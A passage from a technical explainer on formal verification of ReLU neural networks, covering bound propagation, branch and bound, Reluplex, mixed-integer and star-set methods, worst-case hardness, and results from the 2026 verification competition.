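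A requirement to advise "clear" when the intruder is far away would rule it out, and properties 6 and 10 already impose this requirement on two networks in some situations. Extending it to the rest would make 35 of the real networks fail too, because the counterexamples to property 2 are distant intruders for which "clear" had the worst score. Someone would then have to decide whether an aircraft may keep turning to avoid an intruder more than nine nautical miles away.

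## Proving a property on every path

A verifier must show that a safety property holds on every path, but it can do this without checking each path separately, by calculating a lower bound on the margin over a whole region of inputs. If the bound is positive, the required class has the highest score throughout the region, however many paths the inputs follow.

### Interval bounds

In the two-sensor robot, the margin of "stop" over "go" is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − 0.2. Suppose the owners require "stop" whenever x₁ is at least 0.8. The simplest way to bound the margin is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network.

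| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The lower bound on the margin is −0.2, so a verifier that stopped there would return "unknown". The true minimum is 0.4, and the margin reaches it on each of the three feasible paths through the region (only h₁ on, only h₂ on, or both on).

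Interval arithmetic gives a lower figure because it treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. The margin can be −0.2 only if both are off. In this region, h₁ is off only when x₂ is at most 0.2, and h₂ is off only when x₂ is at least 0.8, so no input turns both off.

Splitting the region at x₂ = 0.5 separates the two cases. In the lower half, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.3, so h₂ is at least 0.3 and the margin is at least 0.1. In the upper half, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at least 0.3, so h₁ is at least 0.3 and the margin is at least 0.1. The two halves cover the region, so this proves the property. The verifier does not need to find the true minimum, because any positive lower bound on the margin is enough.

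Now suppose the owners set a stricter requirement, that the network choose "stop" whenever x₁ is at least 0.5. One interval pass again gives a limit of −0.2, but this time the property is false. At x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0.5, h₁ and h₂ are both 0.05, so "stop" scores 0.1 and "go" scores 0.2. Since the earlier property had the same limit and was true, a negative limit does not show that a property is false.

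Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that repeatedly halving the inputs' ranges tightens interval bounds but becomes much less efficient as the number of inputs rises. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each value depends on the inputs. Let z be the value that a ReLU receives, and suppose z lies between l and u over the region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. In either case its output is already a linear function of z. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, and its output satisfies three linear inequalities:

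- it is at least 0
- it is at least z
- it is at most u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of output against input, these three lines enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the real ReLU. A linear programming solver can use all three. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of methods that need less computation, of which CROWN is the best known. CROWN keeps the upper line but replaces the two lower ones with a single line αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

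CROWN works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU's output with the lower line where that output raises the margin, and with the upper line where it reduces the margin. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear formula that never exceeds the real margin, and finding its minimum over a box takes very little computation.

In the region where x₁ is at least 0.8, h₁ and h₂ are unstable and both raise the margin. With α = 1 for each, the formula is

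(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 = 2x₁ − 1.2

The second reading cancels out, and the lower limit is 0.4, the exact minimum, without any splitting. With α = 0 the limit would be −0.2, the same as for intervals, and with α = ½ it would be 0.1. All three limits are valid, so a verifier can search for better values of α by gradient ascent and stop at any point without risking a false proof.

Xu and colleagues found that bounds optimised in this way can be tighter than those from linear programming. A linear programming solver has to keep l and u fixed for the ReLUs in the inner layers, whereas adjusting α in earlier layers also tightens l and u in later ones.

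Wang, Pei and colleagues calculate that the largest error of a linear bound on a single ReLU is −lu/(u − l), compared with u for a plain interval. For h₁ in this region, l is −0.2 and u is 1, so the largest errors are 0.17 for the linear bound and 1 for the interval. Errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones, so small improvements near the input can make a large difference at the output.

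### What one pass can show

Linear bounds can still be too loose to prove a true property. Suppose the robot must output "go" whenever x₁ is at most 0.19. The margin of "go" over "stop" is h₃ + 0.2 − h₁ − h₂. Its lowest value is 0.01, at x₁ = 0.19 and x₂ = 0, so the property is true. To bound the margin from below, the verifier now needs upper lines for h₁ and h₂. The inputs to both lie between −1 and 0.19, so the lines have a slope of about 0.16. Together, these lines allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 0.22, which gives a lower bound of −0.02 on the margin. Neither changing α nor using linear programming improves this bound.

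Bounds alone can't disprove a property either, because that requires a counterexample. The point where the bound is lowest is a natural candidate, but the network may still satisfy the property there. In the last example, the linear bound reaches −0.02 at x₁ = 0.19 and x₂ = 0.5, among other places, but the network outputs "go" there by a margin of 0.2. Neurify, the tool built by Wang, Pei and colleagues, therefore runs every candidate through the real network before reporting it.

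Verifiers often return "unknown" for properties that are true. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared verifiers on 1,000 MNIST images and a network with five layers of 100 ReLUs. CROWN alone proved robustness for 16% of the images, while Beta-CROWN, which also splits the problem into cases, proved it for 69.9%. The network was therefore robust on more than half of the images without CROWN being able to prove it. Attacks found enough counterexamples to show that no verifier could prove robustness for more than 84.2%.

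### Splitting and bounding again

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one by splitting the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this combination of case splitting and bound propagation as the basis of most modern verifiers. The cases are usually the two states of an unstable ReLU. Every input puts the ReLU in one state or the other, so the two branches together cover the input region.

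A single split on h₂ proves the robot's "go" property, because the margin is positive in both branches. In the branch where h₂ is on, x₂ is at most x₁ and therefore at most 0.19, so h₁ and h₃ are always off. The margin is then exactly 0.2 − x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.01. In the branch where h₂ is off, its upper line disappears from the calculation, and the lower bound on the margin rises to about 0.06. This bound covers all three feasible paths in that branch.

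The verifier generally computes a bound for each branch. It drops the branch if the bound is positive or if the branch contains no inputs. If it finds a real counterexample, it stops and reports a violation. Otherwise it picks another unstable ReLU and splits again. After each split, it can recalculate the range of values that other ReLUs receive, and any that have become stable don't need to be split.

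The order of splits doesn't affect whether the answer is right, but it greatly affects how long the search takes. Many verifiers estimate how much splitting each ReLU would improve the bound and choose the one with the highest estimate. Some compute bounds for the branches of the best few candidates before choosing. For networks with few inputs, splitting the inputs can work well. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits ReLUs instead because the number of input boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs.

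### Branches that contain no inputs

Xu and colleagues proved that sound bounds are not enough to make branch and bound complete, contrary to what researchers had assumed for some time. Methods such as CROWN set a split ReLU's output to zero or to its input, but they don't use the inequality that the split adds. They can therefore split every ReLU and still fail to determine whether the property holds.

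The margin in the robot's network never exceeds 0.8, so the property "stop never leads by more than 1" is true. But suppose the search reaches the infeasible pattern with only h₂ and h₃ on, where the formula for the margin is 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.3. A verifier that leaves out the two conflicting conditions gets an upper limit of 2.3. Because this is above 1 and there are no ReLUs left to split, the verifier can't prove the property.

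Xu and colleagues restored completeness by using linear programming to check whether such branches contain any inputs. This check is slow, so their verifier runs it only when the faster bounding method stops making progress or the list of open branches grows too long.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead build the conditions into the bound. In the impossible branch, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 would both have to be at least zero. Adding β times each of them to the margin, for any β that isn't negative, can therefore only raise it. This gives an upper limit of

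2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.3 + β(x₁ − x₂) + β(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.3 − 0.5β

At β = 3 the limit is 0.8, which is below 1, so the verifier can drop the branch. The limit keeps falling as β grows, which is possible only because the branch is empty. In branches that contain inputs, the same technique tightens the bounds.

Bounds that are quick to compute let a verifier search many more branches. On 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-10 network, an older verifier that bounded each branch by linear programming took an average of 2,368 seconds and explored about 1,000 branches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' verifier took an average of 118 seconds and explored about 208,000. The newer verifier explored roughly 4,000 times as many branches per second, partly because it bounds many at once on a graphics processor.

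### Reluplex and Marabou

An older approach gives the verification problem to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a search over true and false values with a procedure for arithmetic. The direct method writes each ReLU as "either on or off" and leaves the solver to try the combinations. As Albarghouthi explains, the number of times the solver has to call its arithmetic procedure may then grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

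Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to put off splitting as long as possible. Reluplex searches for a counterexample with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first doesn't require the output to be the ReLU of the input. It then corrects the mismatched pairs one at a time.

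One of their examples has a single input x between 0 and 1, and adds the outputs of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The question is whether the total can be at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. It raises the total to 0.5, so one of the ReLUs must output 0.5, and it picks the first.
2. The first ReLU now outputs 0.5 but receives 0, so Reluplex raises the value it receives to 0.5.
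3. That value equals x, so Reluplex raises x to 0.5 as well.
4. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, which is correct.

Every condition now holds, and the answer is x = 0.5. Reluplex found it without splitting on either ReLU.

If Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits on that ReLU to avoid making the same repairs forever. It also narrows the range of each variable as it runs, which often fixes other ReLUs as on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

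When a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, the current branch contains no solution, so Reluplex drops it. Sometimes it can drop more than one branch at once. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth together, because changing them would not remove the contradiction.

Proving ACAS Xu property 3 on 42 networks took 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network. The nested splits reached an average depth of only 22, although each network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple questions about these networks. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

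Marabou, a later verifier, also splits on ReLUs. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), it adds up how far the ReLUs are from agreeing with their inputs, estimates how much each one affects that total, and splits on the one with the greatest estimated effect. SMT methods have much in common with branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, in which splitting ReLUs produces the branches and a relaxed version of the problem provides the bound.

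### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. To write a ReLU in this form, an analyst adds a variable b that can be only 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the following encoding for a ReLU that receives z and outputs y, with an extra variable s:

- y − s = z, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
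- y ≤ M⁺(1 − b)
- s ≤ M⁻b

If b = 0, the last line forces s to be 0, so y = z and the ReLU is on. If b = 1, the second line forces y to be 0, so the ReLU is off. M⁺ and M⁻ are constants chosen in advance. This technique is called a big-M encoding.

The constants have to be large enough. In the region where x₁ is at least 0.8, the input to h₁ ranges from −0.2 to 1, so M⁺ must be at least 1 and M⁻ at least 0.2. If M⁺ were 0.5, inputs with x₁ + x₂ above 1.5 would satisfy neither case. The solver could then report a proof even if a counterexample existed in this gap. Sälzer and Lange also point out that suitable constants are guaranteed to exist only if the input ranges are limited.

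Constants that are too large are safe but slow the search down. The solver first lets b be any number between 0 and 1, solves this relaxed linear program, and then splits on b if necessary. With M⁺ = u and M⁻ = −l, the relaxed program gives exactly the triangle used in linear bounds. If z = 0, for example, the triangle for h₁ allows an output of up to 0.17, while setting both constants to 100 allows up to 50.

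Katz and colleagues tried Gurobi, a commercial solver, on their eight ACAS Xu questions. It solved three within a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Its logs showed that it succeeded only when it could avoid splitting. Their encoding used a "very large" constant for M, which may have made splitting necessary more often. Mixed-integer programming is still useful with tighter constants. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier built on CROWN, uses it for smaller networks after computing tight limits on the values inside them.

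### Star sets

Exact set propagation calculates every output the network can produce for a region. It needs a way of describing sets that stays manageable from layer to layer, and one such description is the star set. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define a star as all the points

c + α₁r₁ + … + α_k r_k

where c is a centre, the r's are directions, and the numbers α₁, …, α_k satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

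An affine step moves the centre and changes the directions but leaves the inequalities unchanged. At an unstable ReLU, the tool splits the star into two. For the on half, it adds the inequality z ≥ 0. For the off half, it adds z ≤ 0 and sets the ReLU's output to zero in the centre and every direction. It drops a star if its inequalities contradict each other.

In the region where x₁ is at least 0.8, h₃ is always off, and splitting on h₁ and h₂ produces four stars. The star in which both are off is empty. The other three correspond to the three feasible paths, and in each the margin ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. This proves that "stop" wins throughout the region and gives the exact range of its margin.

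Because the tool doesn't use the property until the end, it can check several properties of the same region with one calculation. But it has to follow every feasible path, even if a crude bound would have proved the property immediately. The tool could use the triangle instead of splitting, which would leave one larger star. It would then be sound but incomplete, like any other method that relies on bounds alone.

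### Why the search always reaches an answer

A complete verifier must never return "unknown". Liu and colleagues list termination, the guarantee that the verifier finishes, as a separate requirement. For ReLU networks, the four methods meet both requirements for the same three reasons.

First, splitting never loses a counterexample, because the two branches together contain every input in the region. Second, the splitting has to end. Each split settles one ReLU, so N unstable ReLUs produce at most 2ᴺ final branches. Third, the network is linear in a final branch, so linear programming can determine exactly whether the branch contains a counterexample, as long as the linear program includes the inequalities that define the branch.

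If the property is true, the verifier eventually drops every branch and reports "proved". Otherwise, it finds a counterexample in one of the branches. The methods differ in how they represent a branch and how early they can drop it.

| Method | One case | When the verifier drops it |
|---|---|---|
| SMT with delayed splitting | Some ReLUs fixed, the rest under repair | The limits on a variable contradict each other, or simplex finds no solution |
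| Mixed-integer program | Some of the b variables fixed at 0 or 1 | The relaxed program has no solution, or its lowest margin is already positive |
| Star sets | One star | The star is empty, or all of its outputs satisfy the property |
| Branch and bound with linear bounds | Some ReLUs fixed, the rest between lines | The limit on the margin is positive, or the case contains no inputs |

This argument doesn't establish how fast verification is, and it assumes exact arithmetic, although most verifiers round their numbers. It also works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, with one case for each piece.

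### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This is the counterpart of Wurm's co-NP result for checking rules. Sälzer and Lange confirmed the NP-completeness result but found mistakes in both halves of the original proof.

Sälzer and Lange prove hardness by turning a logical formula into a network, as Wurm later did. The formula comes from 3-SAT, the hard problem of deciding whether a formula such as (A or B or not C) and (not A or B or D) can be true. The formula has m clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The network has one hidden layer and one input between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables.

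For each input x, the network computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance between x and ½. This distance is at most ½, and reaches ½ only when x is 0 or 1. For each clause, the network computes

ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three terms)

where a variable contributes its input x and a negated variable contributes 1 − x. For "A or B or not C", this is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), or ReLU(c − a − b). When every input is 0 or 1, the result is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

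The network's output is the sum of all the distances minus the sum of all the clause values. It is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "the output stays below n/2" therefore fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast verifier for all such networks, which have only 2n + m ReLUs, would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The 2017 proof used a different test, meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that every input between 0 and 1 passes that test. If all the inputs are set to ½, each clause has a total of 1½, which is enough to count as true, so every formula would appear satisfiable. Measuring the distance from ½ fixes the problem.

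The other half of the proof must show that counterexamples are easy to check. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but did not show that, when the property fails, some counterexample can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU, as Wurm also does, and use linear programming, which guarantees that some counterexample is short enough.

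The problem remains NP-hard even if the network has a single hidden layer and one output, or if its only constants are zero, one positive number and one negative number. However, if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, checking every combination takes polynomial time. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. Checking property 3 on the ACAS Xu networks took about 1,240 splits per network, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

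### Properties with a margin of zero

The robot outputs "stop" whenever x₁ is at least 0.6, if ties go to "stop". At x₁ = 0.6, the classes tie for every x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6, so the lowest margin is zero.

Interval arithmetic cannot prove this property, however finely the verifier splits the inputs. In a strip of width w within the tied range of x₂, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −w on the margin. Halving the strip's width only halves the shortfall, so the search never ends. If the property covered only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.61, the lowest margin would be 0.02, and strips narrower than 0.02 would be enough to prove it. Splitting the inputs therefore takes more work as the true margin approaches zero.

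Linear bounds give 2x₁ − 1.2 here, which is zero at x₁ = 0.6. This proves the property if ties go to "stop". Whoever writes the query has to choose between "at least zero" and "above zero", and researchers are not always careful about the difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define their goal as proving that the margin is above zero, but they accept a lower limit of zero as proof, which allows ties.

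The completeness proof is also weaker when the true lowest margin is zero. It relies on gradient ascent to find the best value of β in each final branch, but gradient ascent can approach that value without reaching it in a finite number of steps. If the true margin is 0.01, the lower limit still becomes positive eventually, but if the true margin is zero, the limit may stay slightly negative forever. The listed algorithm stops once its upper and lower limits on the lowest margin are close enough together, and it may not have found a proof or a counterexample by then.

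### Smooth activations

A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so fixing its state doesn't make the network linear, and the third step of the completeness argument fails. A verifier can divide the sigmoid's input range into short intervals and enclose the curve between two lines on each. Shorter intervals bring the lines closer to the curve, but the lines never match it exactly.

Katz and colleagues describe an early method that approximated sigmoids with straight segments and refined the segments whenever the SMT solver returned a false counterexample, but it handled at most 20 hidden units. Current tools such as α,β-CROWN do much better. It computes linear bounds for sigmoids and many other smooth functions, and an extension called GenBaB lets it split on these functions too.

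A verifier with exact arithmetic can settle any property whose lowest margin isn't zero by splitting the inputs finely enough. If the lowest margin is positive, the lower bounds on it eventually become positive too. If it is negative, testing a point in every piece eventually finds a counterexample. If it is zero, the search may never end. For example, suppose one class scores sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) and another always scores 1. The two sigmoids add up to 1 for every x, so the classes tie and the second never beats the first. But if the verifier bounds the two sigmoids separately with straight lines, the lower bound on the margin is negative on every interval, however short.

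## How often complete verifiers reach an answer

A complete verifier is certain to reach an answer only if it has enough time, and in practice everyone who runs one sets a time limit. If the verifier hasn't finished by then, it returns "unknown", as an incomplete verifier would. Only experiments can show how often this happens. The broadest recent one is VNN-COMP 2026, the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report.

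### The 2026 competition

The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The people who proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which generally could total no more than six hours. The organisers ran all 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team could choose a machine with a GPU or one with more CPUs.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" scored zero, so guessing gained points on average only if the guesses were right more than 15 times in 16. Tools got no bonus for speed. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

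| Tool | Proved | Violated | Decided | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46.0% |

Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in only two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, combining bounds, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. An AI agent can therefore now help researchers reimplement the field's main methods so that they work nearly as well as the leading verifier.

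α,β-CROWN's 93.8% is a poor forecast of how often it would reach an answer on a new network. The participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed seven of the 24. Almost a third of the instances concern the small text filters in the safeNLP benchmark, and both leading tools reached an answer on all of them. Without that benchmark, the share of instances α,β-CROWN answered falls to 90.9%.

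α,β-CROWN decided every instance in 13 benchmarks. Of the 209 it missed elsewhere (one of them through a wrong answer), 190 come from five sets of robustness queries on image classifiers. The largest group, with 77, involves vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample for any of the 200 queries, but the benchmark's makers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 77 extra proofs need checking.

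### What splitting adds

α,β-CROWN usually works in three stages, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes. It first attacks the network, following gradients from many starting points in search of a counterexample. If the attack fails, it computes bounds over the whole region, and it splits only if the bounds are inconclusive. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a baseline for the competition, stops after the first two stages.

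SuperSimple decided 1,613 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, but splitting doesn't explain the whole gap. SuperSimple decided no instances in eight benchmarks, which accounts for 470 of the missing answers. One of these benchmarks uses networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Eight other tools each found all 17 of its counterexamples, and a simple attack can look for counterexamples without splitting, so SuperSimple probably couldn't run those networks properly.

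On the other 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,087 counterexamples and 1,607 proofs. Splitting therefore seems to matter far more for proofs than for counterexamples. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern on four sets of queries about image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN's initial attack found every known counterexample before any splitting began.

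The comparison of proofs is still unfair to SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor. The makers of two image benchmarks had also removed the queries that could be proved with CROWN's bounds alone. SuperSimple proved nothing on those two benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN proved 266 properties.

ACAS Xu and the text filters give a cleaner comparison, because their networks are small and nobody reports filtering the queries in this way. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties for ACAS Xu and 161 of the 418 for the text filters, or 39% in both cases. The other 61% needed splitting or one of α,β-CROWN's other refinements. The proportion was much higher on a benchmark of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

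### ACAS Xu after nine years

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each reached an answer on all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The property held in 139 checks and failed in 47. α,β-CROWN finished most checks in less than three seconds.

One of the hardest of the 186 checks was property 2 on a network that satisfies it. α,β-CROWN proved it in 12.9 seconds and PyRAT in 13.1, but eight of the 13 tools reached no answer. Faster hardware explains only part of the progress since 2017. Graphics processors are not essential, since the star-set tool nnenum correctly decided 183 of the 186 checks without one.

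Property 7, which covers the whole domain of its network, is false. Katz and colleagues found no violation in 2017, but α,β-CROWN found one in 0.37 seconds. Properties 3 and 4 also fail on three networks each. These appear to be the networks that Katz and colleagues left out, so the fault may lie in applying the properties to them.

Outside the regular track, α,β-CROWN also decided all 50 of the new queries about ACAS Xu networks with the same structure.

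### The same function with more paths

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University created ReluSplitter because many benchmark queries had become too easy. Their program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs in the input region being verified.

For example, suppose the two-sensor robot's x₁ is between 0.8 and 1 and its x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Throughout this region h₁ and h₂ are on and h₃ is off, so there is only one path. The margin of "stop" over "go" is 2x₁ − 1.2, and linear bounds give its exact minimum, 0.4.

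Now let z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, the value that h₁ receives, and replace h₁ = ReLU(z) with

ReLU(0.4 + ReLU(z − 0.4) − ReLU(0.4 − z))

The two inner terms differ by z − 0.4, so the new expression equals ReLU(z) for every input. But z ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 in this region, so both inner ReLUs are unstable. Two paths now cover a nonzero area, one on each side of z = 0.4. The best linear bound on the margin falls to 0.25 because it treats the two inner ReLUs separately. A verifier that has to prove a margin of 0.3 must now split the problem into cases, although the robot behaves as before.

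The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark has 120 instances, apparently 20 original queries plus five rewrites of each. The times for one such group, in seconds, show how differently the tools respond.

| Tool | Original network | Five rewritten networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.98 | 1.05 to 1.08 |
| Vibecheck | 3.43 | 3.36 to 3.42 |
| PyRAT | 2.01 | 3.70 to 99.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 10.9 | 24.7 to 113 |
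| SuperSimple | 24.2 | No answer |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 instances. Some rewrites did slow α,β-CROWN down, in one group from 15.9 seconds to 65.1.

The number of paths depends on both the function and how it is written. Rewriting a network can multiply the paths a proof covers without increasing the number of inputs it covers. The number of paths is also a poor guide to verification time, because some tools handle the extra paths in almost no additional time.

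Rewriting a network can also make it easier to verify. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes a method that shrinks a network before verification. With a limit of 300 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN verified 11 more properties across 12 networks when it used this method, and ran 1.52 times as fast on average. One network shrank about 40-fold on average, but α,β-CROWN ran only 2.5 times as fast on it.

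### Large networks and small regions

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG16's properties. But size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
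| Image generators with a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

Each VGG16 property covers only small changes to one photograph, and some let just a single pixel vary. Across such a small region, most ReLUs can stay either on or off, which leaves few for the verifier to split into cases. The quadrotor network has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties.

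Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation, including multiplying two values that both depend on the input. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their makers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries undecided at a radius of 1/255. The makers had removed the easiest queries, so the failure rate on ordinary images would probably be lower.

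*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* tested larger image classifiers, with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Its method tries out possible splits in advance and records what they imply about other ReLUs. It solved more queries on all four benchmarks, and the trial splits took at most 6% of the running time.

No benchmark in the regular track involves verifying a language model itself. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier analyses only the small classifier, with 128 ReLUs, that takes the list as input. The proof therefore covers a range of values for each number, and which sentences fall within those ranges depends on the language model. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

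### Queries that outlast 1,000 seconds

Some networks are hard to verify even though their developers trained them to be easy to verify. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains that certified training computes bounds on the network's scores around each example and penalises the network for the worst result those bounds allow. The leading methods compute these bounds with interval arithmetic, even though the bounds it gives are loose.

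Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. These queries alone used almost 35 days of running time. The timeout rate varied from 1.32% to 14.33% between networks.

The usual measure for such networks is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Every timeout therefore counts against the network. Two of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 classifiers, one a wider version of the other, show how much this way of counting timeouts matters at a radius of 2/255.

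| Treatment of timeouts | Standard width | Wider version |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Leave them out | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Count them as robust | 72.6% | 74.6% |

The wider network scores almost six points lower on the usual measure, but it could be two points better if all the undecided images were robust. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, so nobody knows which of the two networks is more robust.

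Leaving timeouts out is also risky, because the undecided queries are not a random sample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which verifies parts of networks, leaves out queries that branch and bound doesn't decide within 45 seconds. It also reports the timeout rate, which was between 1% and 5% in its main experiments, so readers can work out how much the omission could matter. Leaving out 1% of queries makes little difference, but leaving out 14% can reverse a ranking.

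### What to do with an "unknown"

The results should list "unknown" as a separate category and include it in the total. A safety case that needs a proof must treat a property with an "unknown" result as unproved. The record should also give the reason for the result, because a timeout, a crash and an unsupported operation need different fixes. It should include the time limit, machine, tool version and settings so that someone else can repeat the attempt.

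A good record also includes the best bounds, which are much more informative than "unknown" alone. For the robot's "go" property, which linear bounds alone could not prove, the record would give a range for the lowest margin, from −0.02 (the bound) to 0.01 (the margin at a tested input).

More time is most likely to help if the lower bound is close to zero and still rising. But if every open branch needs another split, the number of branches doubles, so a slightly longer time limit may not help. Trying another verifier can be faster. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 queries from Kaulen's six networks undecided, and Vibecheck found a counterexample to one of those 22 in 4.2 seconds.

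The engineer can also shrink the region or divide it into pieces, some of which may be easy to verify even if the whole is not. Each proof applies only to its piece, and the engineer must list the remaining pieces as unproved. Reducing the radius of a robustness property until the proof succeeds gives a valid proof, but of a weaker property.

If many queries stay undecided, retraining the network for verifiability may be worthwhile, but it usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that this trade-off depends on several training settings at once, and that careful tuning often improved on published results. They therefore recommend comparing methods across a range of trade-offs instead of at a single setting. After retraining, the engineer has to repeat every proof, including those that had succeeded.

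## How much of the input space the proofs cover

A verifier's proof applies only to the region of inputs specified in the query, so a network can pass every query and still be unsafe at an input that no query covered. To find out how much of the network's behaviour the proofs cover, an engineer has to compare the proved regions with the whole input domain.

### Points and small boxes

Measured by volume, any finite number of tests covers none of the input space, because each test checks a single point, which has zero volume. Developers once tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* points out that this is not enough to prove that a continuous network has no faults. Tests can still estimate how often a network fails on the kinds of input the tester samples.

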